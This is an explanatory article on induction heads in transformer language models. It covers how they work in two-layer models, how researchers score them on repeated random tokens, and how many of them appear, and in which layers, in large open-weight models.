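# Induction heads in large pretrained language models: how they are detected and what they do

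## What an induction head is and how it works in a two-layer model

An induction head is a component of a transformer language model, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT and Claude, that helps the model continue repeated text. Suppose the word A appeared earlier in a passage, followed by B. When A appears again, the induction head finds the earlier B and makes the model more likely to predict B next. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues discovered these heads at the AI company Anthropic while analyzing very small transformers, and described them in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Their models had at most two layers and lacked the MLP layers that hold about two-thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer.

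The language models people use, which have dozens of layers and billions of parameters, also contain heads that continue repeated text. It is harder to establish whether those heads use the same mechanism as the ones in a two-layer model, and how much of a large model's behaviour depends on them.

### Tokens, layers and logits

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of around 50,000 entries. It converts each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and each layer then adds to that vector. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at each position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities for the next token, so a token with a higher logit is more likely.

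Researchers call the running vector at each position the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its result back in, which makes the stream a plain sum of everything written so far. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks, write the stream after layer $\ell$ (leaving aside a rescaling step) as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

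where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector and the other terms are the outputs of each layer's attention heads and MLP. Because it is a sum, a researcher can pull out one component's contribution and measure what it does to the logits.

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention heads move information between positions, and each layer has several heads working in parallel. At every position, a head assigns weights that add up to one across that position and the ones before it. A head "attends" to a token when it puts much of this weight there. The head then copies information from the positions it attends to, transforms it, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position.

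Elhage and colleagues showed that a head's work splits into two separable parts. The QK circuit (for "query" and "key") decides where the head attends: the current position supplies a query vector, each available position supplies a key vector, and the weight goes where query and key match best. The OV circuit ("output" and "value") decides what the head writes once it attends there. With $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$, the head's output at position $i$ is

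$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j\right)$$

The matrix $W_{QK}$ affects only the attention weights $A$, and $W_{OV}$ affects only what gets copied. This separation makes attention-only models readable. If a researcher records the attention weights in one run and holds them fixed in a second, the logits become a linear function of the input tokens. The researcher can then multiply the matrices together and look up which tokens raise the logits of which others, though with a 50,000-token vocabulary the table for a single head has about 2.5 billion entries.

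### A repeated name, step by step

Take the text "Mrs Dursley locked the door because Mrs", and treat each word as one token. The model has reached position 7, the second "Mrs", and must predict what comes next. In the two-layer mechanism, this happens:

1. In layer 1, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one just before it. At position 2, "Dursley", it attends to "Mrs" and adds a record to the residual stream: the preceding token was "Mrs". The record can occupy different dimensions from those that hold "Dursley" itself, so position 2 now carries both pieces of information.
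2. In layer 2, the induction head forms its query at position 7 from the current token, "Mrs". Its keys come from the records that the previous-token head left behind. The record at position 2 matches, so the induction head attends to "Dursley".
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies the identity of the attended token into the residual stream at position 7, and the unembedding turns this into a higher logit for "Dursley".

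Each key in an induction head describes the token just before the key's position. When the current token is "Mrs", the head therefore attends to the word that followed an earlier "Mrs". The identity of that word has almost no effect on where the head attends and matters only for what the head copies. If the current token has not appeared earlier, the head attends to the special token at the start of the text and writes almost nothing.

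This mechanism doesn't depend on what the tokens mean. Elhage and colleagues tested this by giving their model a random sequence of tokens, repeated three times, so that knowledge of English couldn't help. The induction heads still attended to the right places.

Such a blunt rule can also make predictions worse. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), the follow-up from the same company, compared a model's predictions on the first paragraph of Harry Potter before and after the short period of training when induction heads form. The model became far better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that recurs. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

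The same account is visible in the weights. Write $t_i$ for the token at position $i$, as a vector with a single 1 in it, $W_E$ for the matrix that turns tokens into vectors, and $W_{OV}^{\mathrm{prev}}$ for the previous-token head's OV matrix. The induction head's attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ then contains the term

$$t_i^{\top}\, W\, t_{j-1}, \qquad W = W_E^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{\mathrm{prev}}\, W_E$$

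which compares the current token with the token before the candidate. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because an earlier head's output feeds the key. For the mechanism to work, $W$ has to favour pairs of identical tokens, and the OV circuit has to raise the logit of whatever token it receives. Both properties tend to show up as positive eigenvalues, and all the induction heads in their two-layer model scored near the extreme on both counts. They treat this as strong evidence and stop short of calling it proof, since a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some of the tokens it is supposed to copy.

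Even for a two-layer model, this account is a simplification. After publication, the group found a bug in the code that measured which heads feed into which, and the corrected figure showed that two of the induction heads also use the output of a head that attends to the last several tokens. In a replication published with Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced the learned attention of heads in two-layer models with idealised versions and measured how much of each head's benefit remained. Exact previous-token attention preserved 99% of the previous-token head's benefit. For the induction head, a rule that attends to exact one-token matches and otherwise to the first token preserved about 65%. Adding matches on two tokens in a row recovered another 10%, which left about a quarter of the benefit unaccounted for.

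### Why one layer is not enough

A single head computes each attention score from the current position and the candidate position. The induction rule also depends on the token before the candidate, so an earlier layer must have added that token's information to the candidate position. Olsson and colleagues tested this by changing the architecture so that each key blended a token's own key with the previous token's. One-layer models with this change became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, which ordinary one-layer models can barely do.

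In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove that a one-layer transformer can do the task only if its size grows in proportion to the length of the text. They define size as the number of heads times the width of the vectors times the bits of precision in the numbers. With two layers, a constant number of heads and a constant width are enough, and the precision need only grow with the logarithm of the length. Their proof for one layer involves two people, Alice, who holds a list of possible continuations, and Bob, who knows which entry is the correct one. If a small one-layer transformer could do the task, Alice could use it to send Bob a message shorter than her list from which he could recover any entry he liked, which is impossible.

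### Two measures with one name

Induction heads attract interest largely because they may play a role in in-context learning, a model's ability to improve using its prompt without changing its weights. Researchers measure this ability in two ways that are easy to confuse.

One measure is few-shot accuracy, which is how often the model correctly completes a new input after seeing a handful of worked examples in the prompt, such as English words with their French translations. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) uses ten examples per prompt and chooses test items whose answers do not appear among them, so the model cannot get the right answer by copying a token from the prompt.

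The other measure is how much better the model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Olsson and colleagues call it the in-context learning score, while Yin and Steinhardt recommend the plainer name "token-loss difference". The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Verbatim copying can help here because long texts repeat names and phrases. After induction heads form, the difference is about 0.4 nats (units of natural logarithm), so the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th, as a geometric average. Surprisingly, this figure is nearly the same for a tiny two-layer model and for one with 13 billion parameters, so it mostly does not capture what larger models do better with a prompt.

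The choice of measure matters most when researchers use ablation to find out what heads do. They replace one component's contribution with zero, or with an uninformative substitute such as its average, then run the model and record what gets worse. Yin and Steinhardt found that ablating induction heads affects token-loss difference more than few-shot accuracy, so a claim that these heads "drive in-context learning" can be right or wrong depending on which quantity its author means.

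### From mechanism to behaviour

Reading the mechanism off the weights worked because the models had few layers and no MLPs. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to its input, so nobody can multiply straight through it as one can through frozen attention, and every extra layer adds more paths by which one component can influence another. Olsson and colleagues wanted to study models of up to 13 billion parameters. They therefore stopped defining induction heads by their wiring and defined them by what they do on a repeated sequence of random tokens. A head counts if it shows two properties:

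- **Prefix matching:** it attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.
- **Copying:** its output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

Random tokens matter here because in ordinary prose a head could attend to the right word just because that word often follows the current one. Real heads show both properties to varying degrees, so any count of induction heads also depends on the scoring method and the threshold.

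The behavioural definition works at any scale, but it does not specify how the head works, and at least one other circuit also meets it. Olsson and colleagues report evidence of this circuit in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) lays out the steps. In the Dursley example, an early head at the second "Mrs" attends to the first "Mrs" and copies its position, 1. The induction head adds one and attends to position 2. The output is the same, but this circuit uses no previous-token head, and the earlier head changes the induction head's query instead of its key. The circuit requires position information in the residual stream, which many models do not put there.

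Induction heads in other models can work differently from the two-layer mechanism. Masked diffusion language models fill in blanked-out tokens, so the position to be predicted has no visible token from which to build a query. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) traces induction heads in these models to earlier heads that help build both the query and the key. The two-layer mechanism also has no MLP, but in an ordinary left-to-right model with 12 layers, *What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) found that zeroing the first MLP layer disabled both a previous-token head and an induction head.

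In 2021, Elhage and colleagues asserted that large models form many induction heads, and that their basic building block is the same K-composition with a previous-token head. The promised follow-up did not settle the matter, because the group still could not reverse-engineer induction heads in models with MLP layers. The group also proposed the bolder hypothesis that such heads, working on similar meanings as well as identical tokens, perform most in-context learning in large models, but rated its own evidence for this as medium and correlational.

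A high score on repeated random tokens shows that a head in a large model behaves like an induction head. Showing that the head relies on a previous-token head and showing what the model would lose without the induction head each require separate evidence.

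## Scoring heads on repeated random tokens

Researchers look for induction heads in a pretrained model by running it on a block of random tokens followed by a copy of the same block, and recording where each head attends. Each token in the block is drawn independently from the vocabulary, so knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help the model predict the next token. The model can make useful predictions only in the second copy, by using the first.

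The test also works on unusual models. Fittschen and colleagues could use it on models with freshly initialised token embeddings because it depends on where heads attend, not on what the embeddings encode. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) applies it to SpiritLM, a model that reads both text and speech tokens, using random text, random speech and a mix of both. High scores were distributed similarly across the heads in all three cases, though their strength varied with the kind of token.

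### The prefix-matching score

Suppose the block has $N$ tokens and appears twice, so positions 1 to $N$ hold the first copy and positions $N+1$ to $2N$ hold the second. The token at position $i$ in the second copy also stood at position $i-N$. The token that followed it there is at position $i-N+1$, and an induction head should attend to that position. Write $a_{i,j}$ for the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$. The prefix-matching score is the average weight on the correct position. With $k$ for a token's place within the block, so that $i = N+k$, it is:

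$$\mathrm{PM} = \frac{a_{N+1,\,2} + a_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1} a_{N+k,\,k+1}$$

The sum stops one position early because the last token of the first copy has no successor within that copy. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) uses this version with different indices, and *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) applies it to speech recognisers built on language models.

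In this example, a block of four tokens, "lamp river seven cloud", appears twice in a row. The table shows invented attention weights for one head at positions 5, 6 and 7, with the correct target for each in bold. Some cells are empty because a position cannot attend to later ones.

| Current token | lamp (1) | river (2) | seven (3) | cloud (4) | lamp (5) | river (6) | seven (7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
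| lamp (5) | 0.10 | **0.80** | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | | |
| river (6) | 0.15 | 0.03 | **0.70** | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | |
| seven (7) | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | **0.85** | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The score is $(0.80 + 0.70 + 0.85)/3 \approx 0.78$. A head that spreads its attention evenly would put 1/5, 1/6 and 1/7 on the three targets, for a score of about 0.17. This baseline is high because the block is so short. With a block of 50 tokens, it falls to about 0.014, and with 1,000 tokens to about 0.0007. At normal block lengths, a score of 0.3 is far above chance.

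The formula is a safer guide to implementing the score than the original paper's prose, which has the direction wrong in places. In their appendix, Olsson and colleagues describe attention to the tokens that "preceded" the same token in earlier repeats. In the table, this would mean reading 0.15 from the second row and 0.02 from the third, so a strong induction head would score too low to be recognized. A correction from September 2022 introduced another error. It replaced "preceded by the current token", which was right, with "followed by", which contradicts the paper's next sentence, where the head attends to the token that induction would suggest comes next.

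Many papers call this quantity the induction score, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses that term for attention to the earlier occurrence itself, at position $i-N$. The head in the table would score 0.05 on that measure. Switching to the usual target leaves 86.9% of the paper's head labels unchanged, so the two measures often give the same classification, though they measure different behaviour. *HeadMem* (2026), which studies heads that retrieve information from long texts, reports both, calling the usual measure an induction score and attention to the earlier occurrence a duplicate-token score.

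### Four protocols and what they change

Researchers use the same basic test with different settings. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) uses a block twice as long as the original and keeps the four copies. Other papers use only two copies, and their block lengths vary widely.

| Protocol | Tokens per block | Copies | Choice of tokens |
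|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | 25 | 4, after a start token | Without the commonest and rarest |
| Crosbie and Shutova | 50 | 4 | Without the commonest 4% and rarest 4% |
| Yin and Steinhardt | 50 | 2 | Uniform over the vocabulary |
| Bajaj and colleagues | 1,000 | 2 | Common tokens only |

The highest possible score can depend on the number of copies. In the fourth copy, each token has three earlier occurrences and therefore three correct targets, but a head's attention weights at any position add up to one. Averaging over every target separately gives a perfect head a score of at most 0.5, because the three later copies contain six targets per token and only three units of attention to cover them. Crosbie and Shutova report scores of up to 0.98, so they must have summed the weights on all the correct targets at each position before averaging. Their verbal description fits either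 method, and averaging over targets separately would give much lower scores for the same heads.

Using two copies avoids this ambiguity, but the denominator can reintroduce it. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* divides the attention on correct targets by all the attention in the sequence, including attention from the first copy, where no correct target exists. With two copies of 100 tokens and a start token, a head can score at most 100/201, or just under 0.5, even though the paper describes a perfect head as scoring 1. Yin and Steinhardt also normalise by total attention. The same cut-off, such as 0.3, can therefore be stricter under one formula than under another.

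Block length determines how far back the head must attend. With two copies of an $N$-token block, the correct target is always $N-1$ positions behind the current token, or 49 for a block of 50 and 999 for a block of 1,000. A head that works well over short distances may fail over long ones, so *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts the passing heads separately at each of several sequence lengths.

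The choice of tokens matters because some vocabulary entries hardly appeared in training, and a head might fail on them for reasons unrelated to induction. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) skips the first 100 entries, which include special and reserved tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) instead shuffled the tokens of a real document from the Pile, a large public collection of text. This keeps rare tokens rare, but common ones such as "the" can occur several times within a block, which gives the head more than one position to attend to. Uniform draws mostly avoid such repeats. In a block of 50 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, the chance of any repeat is about 2%.

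The number of sequences probably matters least. Olsson and colleagues average over ten sequences and Crosbie and Shutova over five, and both score about 750 positions per head. Yin and Steinhardt use 1,000 sequences.

These differences can't explain every disagreement in the published scores. Bajaj and colleagues report a mean score of 0.34 across the heads of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.54 across those of Mistral-7B, with most heads in a model scoring about the same. In Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the first model, Crosbie and Shutova found that only about 3% of heads reach 0.3. A longer block should lower an ordinary head's score towards 0.0007. The printed formula seems unable to produce these averages, and the code may have computed something else. The ranking still seems informative, because removing the top-ranked heads generally weakened the models' tendency to predict the token after a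 repeated one, but the absolute values shouldn't be compared with those from other papers.

### The copying score

Prefix matching depends only on a head's QK circuit. A second score tests the OV circuit, and so what the head writes. Olsson and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. Run the model on 25 random tokens, without repeating them.
2. Take the vector that the head adds to the residual stream and multiply it by the unembedding matrix. The result is the head's direct contribution to every logit, before any later layer acts on it. This technique is known as direct logit attribution.
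3. Subtract the mean of these contributions. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences matter.
4. Set negative values to zero, which leaves only the tokens that the head promotes.
5. Divide the value for the attended token by the total for all the tokens in the sample.
6. Rescale the ratio to run from −1, for a head that raises only other tokens, to 1, for a head that raises only the attended token.

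Suppose a head attends to "river" and, after step 3, contributes 3.0 to the logit for "river", 0.6 to "seven", 0.4 to "cloud" and −0.5 to "lamp". Step 4 sets the −0.5 to zero. The ratio is then $3.0/4.0 = 0.75$, which rescales to $2 \times 0.75 - 1 = 0.5$. The paper gives the maximum of the unscaled ratio as 0.5 instead of 1, so its denominator must differ a little from the one here. The end points after rescaling are the same.

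Because the tokens do not repeat, this test measures what a head copies when it has no match to find. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) instead measures copying on the repeated sequences, where an induction head can find a match. It compares the head's contribution to the copied token's logit with its contributions to the logits of 512 random tokens absent from the sequence, and expresses the difference in standard deviations so that a head can't score well merely by writing a large vector.

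Another version of the copying score needs no input text. It multiplies together the matrices that lead from a token, through the head, to the logits:

$$M = W_U\, W_O\, W_V\, W_E, \qquad \text{copying score} = \frac{\sum_k \lambda_k}{\sum_k |\lambda_k|}$$

Here $W_E$ turns tokens into vectors, $W_V$ and $W_O$ make up the head's OV circuit, $W_U$ is the unembedding, and the $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of $M$. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits. If the eigenvalues were 3, 2 and −1, the score would be $4/6 \approx 0.67$. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* uses this version and requires induction heads to score above zero. The calculation assumes the head's input is raw token embeddings. That is reasonable in a two-layer model without MLPs, but by the middle of a large model, the input also includes the outputs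 of many earlier layers.

Feucht and colleagues measure copying by intervening on the model. They build a clean prompt in which a random sequence $x_1 \dots x_n$ is followed by further random tokens $r_1, r_2, \dots$, and then the sequence $x_1 \dots x_n$ appears again. The model should now predict $r_1$. They also build a corrupted prompt with the same second half but a different set of random tokens in the first, so the model has no reason to predict $r_1$. They run the model on the corrupted prompt, replace one head's output at the last position with its output from the clean prompt, and record how much the probability of $r_1$ rises:

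$$\text{token copying} = P(r_1 \mid \text{corrupted, with the head's clean output}) - P(r_1 \mid \text{corrupted})$$

The result is averaged over 1,024 random sequences. A variant of the test is used to find heads that copy whole words or names. Unlike direct logit attribution, the test includes what later layers do with the head's output. It also combines matching and copying in a single number, because a head that attended to the wrong place in the clean prompt has nothing useful to transfer.

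In Llama-2-7b, the token-copying score correlated with the prefix-matching score at 0.63. The correlation was significant in all four models tested, though the paper describes the plots as noisy. In Llama-2-7b, one score accounts for about 40% of the variance in the other, and many heads attend to the right token more than they help the model predict it, or the reverse.

### Agreement with the weights

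A behavioural score is more convincing if it agrees with what a head's weights imply it should do. Olsson and colleagues checked this in their small attention-only models, where they could calculate both. For copying, the score from the six steps correlated well with the eigenvalue version.

To check prefix matching, they first measured how strongly each head attends to the preceding token on an ordinary text. Then, for each later head, they computed the matrix $W$ from the two-layer mechanism for its pairing with each head in an earlier layer. They combined these matrices, giving more weight to the earlier heads that behaved most like previous-token heads, and summed the eigenvalues of the result. A large positive sum means the later head favours positions where the preceding token is the same as the current one. This sum also correlated well with the prefix-matching score.

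So in small attention-only models, heads that pass the behavioural test generally have the weights of the two-layer mechanism. The result is weaker evidence about large models, because the calculation covers only one path, from the token embeddings through a single previous-token head, and leaves out the MLPs. A head that attends to the right position by another route, such as the position-copying circuit described earlier, could pass the behavioural test and fail the weight-based one.

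Some newer evidence from larger models links the score to the weights more loosely. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) computes a number $\rho$ for each head that reflects how closely its attention is tied to rotary position embeddings, a common way to encode the distance between tokens. Induction heads match on content, so they should have a low $\rho$. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation between $\rho$ and the induction score ranged from −0.55 to −0.74. In each model, the ten strongest induction heads had $\rho$ values in the lowest 30%. The paper treats a low $\rho$ as necessary but not sufficient for induction, so a high $\rho$ can be used to rule heads out. The measure doesn't show which earlier heads an induction head relies on.

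### Attention that rests on the first token

A head's attention weights must add up to one even when there is nothing to match, so many heads put the spare weight on the first token. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* reports that in GPT-2 small, the head with the highest matching score, head 1 in layer 5, attends mostly to the start token throughout the first copy and switches to the correct targets in the second. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* classifies between 35% and 63% of heads as attending mainly to the first token.

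Olsson and colleagues found that some heads that do prefix matching on real text get abnormally low scores when the test sequence has no start token. They included the token in their prefix-matching test but say they left it out of their copying test by mistake.

Even with a start token, a head may leave much of its attention there while copying from the right place. The vector it picks up from the start token is usually small, so this attention has little effect on the output. Feucht and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each weight by the length of the value vector at that position, $\lVert v_j \rVert$, and rescaling the results to add up to one:

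$$\tilde a_{i,j} = \frac{a_{i,j}\,\lVert v_j \rVert}{\sum_k a_{i,k}\,\lVert v_k \rVert}$$

A head might put 0.6 of its attention on the start token, 0.3 on the correct target and 0.1 elsewhere. If its value vectors have length 0.1 at the start token and 2 everywhere else, multiplying each attention weight by the length of its value vector and normalizing gives the target a corrected weight of $0.6/0.86 \approx 0.70$. This is a better description of what the head moves than the raw weight of 0.3.

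The correction can also give a high score to a head that is barely active. If the same head puts 0.95 on the start token, 0.04 on the target and 0.01 elsewhere, the corrected weight on the target is about 0.41, which passes a cut-off of 0.3 even though the head moves very little information. Value-weighted scores are useful for finding where a head's output comes from, but the size of that output needs a separate measure.

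### Where to draw the line

Olsson and colleagues describe a continuum of scores with a clear group of heads well above chance. Their plots show a sharper division in small models than in large ones, so the cut-off is harder to justify in large models, where researchers most want to use it.

Some papers classify a head as an induction head if it reaches a minimum score. Fittschen and colleagues and *Copy-Paste Language Models* both use 0.3, while *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses 0.15. Yin and Steinhardt instead take the top 2% of heads, which is one head in their smallest model and about 20 in Llama 2 7B. Taking a fixed share makes it easy to compare the effects of removing the same fraction of heads from different models, but it would also label some heads as induction heads in a model that had none.

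*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* combines the two approaches. It sorts the heads by score, draws a straight line from the highest point on the curve to the lowest, and looks for the elbow, the rank at which the curve lies farthest from the line. Writing $K_{0.1}$ and $K_{0.3}$ for the number of heads that score above 0.1 and 0.3, it keeps the top

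$$K = \max\big(\min(K_{\text{elbow}},\, K_{0.1}),\; K_{0.3}\big)$$

heads. The elbow adapts to each model, but no head below 0.1 can enter and no head above 0.3 can drop out. The two limits are still arbitrary, though they stop the elbow from producing an absurd answer.

The number of heads that pass the cut-off is a poor guide to how well a model copies, whichever rule sets it. *Copy-Paste Language Models* adds a dedicated copying component to models with 1.7 billion parameters. On sequences of 128 tokens, these models have 4 heads above the cut-off, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, yet they copy random sequences better.

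### Random tokens and ordinary text

The score measures what a head does when the input is full of exact repeats, which are less common in ordinary text. The strongest induction head in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, scores 0.94 on random tokens, the highest of the model's 208 heads. But it does very little on generic text, where *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks it 203rd of 208 by how far heads depart from their average behaviour. The paper finds the same pattern in GPT-2, where induction heads are mostly inactive until something triggers them.

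A low score can also mislead. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) disabled the heads of Qwen2.5-1.5B one at a time to find which matter most when the model must answer from text in its prompt. Only one of the top eight was also among the ten strongest induction heads. The two most important heads ranked 188th and 333rd out of 336 by induction score, so a search using random tokens would have missed both.

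Still, the random-token score has some relevance to real tasks. *HeadMem* identifies heads by how they respond to questions about a text, and this measure correlates with the induction score across all the heads in the models it tests. The correlation is unlikely to be chance, but it is too general to show what any single head does.

Scores on repeated random tokens also don't show how much context a head needs. The simplest induction heads match one token, but Olsson and colleagues often saw heads that loosely match several preceding tokens. Once the second copy is a few tokens in, the last four tokens all match the first copy. A head that requires one matching token and a head that requires four therefore get almost the same score, although they would behave very differently on a page of prose where "the" appears thirty times.

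### Is prefix matching enough?

Many papers compute only the prefix-matching score. Drawing on earlier work with OPT-66B, Crosbie and Shutova defend this choice by arguing that high prefix-matching scores are specific to induction heads, while many less relevant heads have high copying scores. Olsson and colleagues' results give this choice some support, since heads with positive prefix-matching scores are more likely to have positive copying scores, and the link is strongest among the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores.

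That defence works for their use of the score, which was to rank the heads and remove the top 1% or 3%. A few heads that match without copying would probably not change the results of such an experiment much. They also acknowledge in a footnote that prefix matching is a proxy, and that confirming an induction head requires looking at its mechanism.

The argument is weaker when the aim is to count induction heads or to say what a particular head does. A head that attends to the right token gets the same prefix-matching score even if it writes something unrelated or lowers that token's logit. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* requires heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to be in the top 5% for both prefix matching and copying. By construction, about 51 of the 1,024 heads pass each test, but only seven pass both. Two or three would pass both by chance if the scores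 were unrelated, so the scores are linked, but most of the top matchers are not among the top copiers. Some of the other 44 or so top matchers may still copy moderately well, since the cut-off is relative.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) more directly compares prefix matching with a measure that covers both where an induction head attends and what it writes. It uses each measure to trace which training examples strengthen the head. The method was worse at finding those examples when it used prefix matching alone, so the head's output evidently carries information that its attention pattern does not.

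Prefix matching is a sensible first filter, especially for choosing heads to remove. Heads that pass it also need a copying score before they can be called induction heads. There is little reason to omit this score, because direct logit attribution can use the same run of the model and adds only a few matrix multiplications.

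## How many induction heads large models have, and in which layers

Olsson and colleagues scored heads in six models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters, which Anthropic had built for several of its projects.

| Layers | Parameters, without embeddings | Heads per layer | Heads in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 million | 8 | 32 |
| 6 | 42 million | 12 | 72 |
| 10 | 200 million | 20 | 200 |
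| 16 | 810 million | 32 | 512 |
| 24 | 2.7 billion | 48 | 1,152 |
| 40 | 13 billion | 40 | 1,600 |

All six models contain induction heads. The paper plots the heads' scores but gives no exact count, because the scores show no sharp division and it sets no cut-off. For models with more than 100 heads, the plots highlight a sample of 100 that favours high prefix-matching scores, which makes strong induction heads look more common than they are. These models also mix ordinary heads with local ones, which can attend only to a fixed window of recent tokens and so miss any earlier occurrence of the current token outside it.

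The results on layers are clearer. In small attention-only models, induction heads form in the last layer. In models with MLPs and five or six layers, they form more in the second-to-last layer. In the 24-layer and 40-layer models, most are in the first half of the network. They can form this early because an induction head needs only one earlier layer to supply information about previous tokens. An early position also gives a head more influence, because later layers can build on its output. A head in layer 15 of 40 has 25 layers after it, whereas a head in the last layer of an attention-only model can only change the logits directly.

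In a replication published with the paper, Tom Lieberum applied the same definition to the public GPT-2 and GPT-Neo model families. He found likely induction heads mostly from the middle layers onward. One is head 20 in layer 21 of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. When a paragraph of Harry Potter appears twice, this head attends from almost every token in the second copy to the token just after its counterpart in the first copy.

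### Counts in open-weight models

Llama-3-8B has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. In Crosbie and Shutova's test, 3% of them, or roughly 30 heads, scored at least 0.3 on prefix matching, and the highest score was 0.98. These heads are spread over various layers, as are the high-scoring heads in InternLM2-20B, a larger model with 2,304 heads.

Yin and Steinhardt compared 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They counted the top 2% of heads in each model as induction heads, so the number depends only on how many heads the model has, and a larger model can be assigned fewer induction heads. Pythia-1B has 128 heads, which are wider than the 384 heads in Pythia-410M. The top 2% is two or three heads in Pythia-1B and seven or eight in Pythia-410M.

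In their data, most induction heads are in early-middle layers, slightly before the function-vector heads, which carry a representation of the task. Induction scores are broadly similar across model sizes, but the highest score rises a little with size while the average of the top 2% falls. The average may fall because the number of strong induction heads grows more slowly than the total number of heads. For example, if a model with 144 heads has three strong ones, they fill its top 2%, but if a model with 1,024 heads has twelve, its top 2% also includes about eight weaker heads. The 12 models come from three families, though, so size isn't the only difference between them.

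### No fixed depth

No simple rule about depth fits these results. Bajaj and colleagues found different patterns in Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models, and contrasted them with the clustering in middle and deep layers that earlier work reported for OPT-66B. Their absolute scores are hard to interpret, but one of their experiments depends only on how the heads rank. They removed high-scoring heads from only the upper or only the lower half of the layers, and measured how much this weakened the model's tendency to predict the token after a repeated one. In every model, removing heads from either half had less effect than removing the same number from all layers. This suggests that the important heads are not all in one half, because removing them from that half should then have had about as much effect.

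Further training can also change where the high scores are. Bajaj and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised scores in the upper layers of Gemma-2-9B. It lowered them somewhat in Llama and Mistral and hardly changed them in Qwen.

### Seven heads or thirty

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* counts seven heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as induction heads. That is 0.7% of the total, compared with about 3% in Llama-3-8B. The count is lower because heads must also copy, and probably not because the prefix-matching test is stricter. The top 5% for prefix matching in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contains about 51 heads, more than the roughly 30 that score at least 0.3 in Llama-3-8B. If the two models have similar scores, the top-5% cut-off is looser than the 0.3 cut-off.

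The two figures aren't directly comparable for several reasons:

- A score of 0.3 is an absolute standard that any number of heads could meet. The top 5% always contains the same number of heads, however well or badly they match.
- Crosbie and Shutova tested only prefix matching, so their figure doesn't show how many of the 30 heads also copy.
- The models differ. One is the base version of Llama 3, and the other is an instruction-tuned version of its successor.
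- Crosbie and Shutova used four copies of each random block, and the sycophancy study used two.

The sycophancy study's rule gives 15 heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and five in Gemma-2-9B-it. Mistral and Llama both have 1,024 heads, and the rule passes the same number of them on each test. The number that pass both tests therefore reflects only how often the best matchers are also the best copiers, which is about 29% of the time in Mistral and 14% in Llama. This difference does not show that Mistral has twice as much induction machinery.

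| Model | Heads | Criterion | Heads that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1,024 | Prefix matching of at least 0.3 | About 30 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,024 | Top 2% for prefix matching | About 20, by definition |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1,024 | Top 5% for both matching and copying | 7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 1,024 | Top 5% for both matching and copying | 15 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 672 | Top 5% for both matching and copying | 5 |

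Counts of seven and thirty induction heads can both be correct for an 8-billion-parameter model, depending on the definition. Under the definition that requires both matching and copying, the thirty heads are only candidates.

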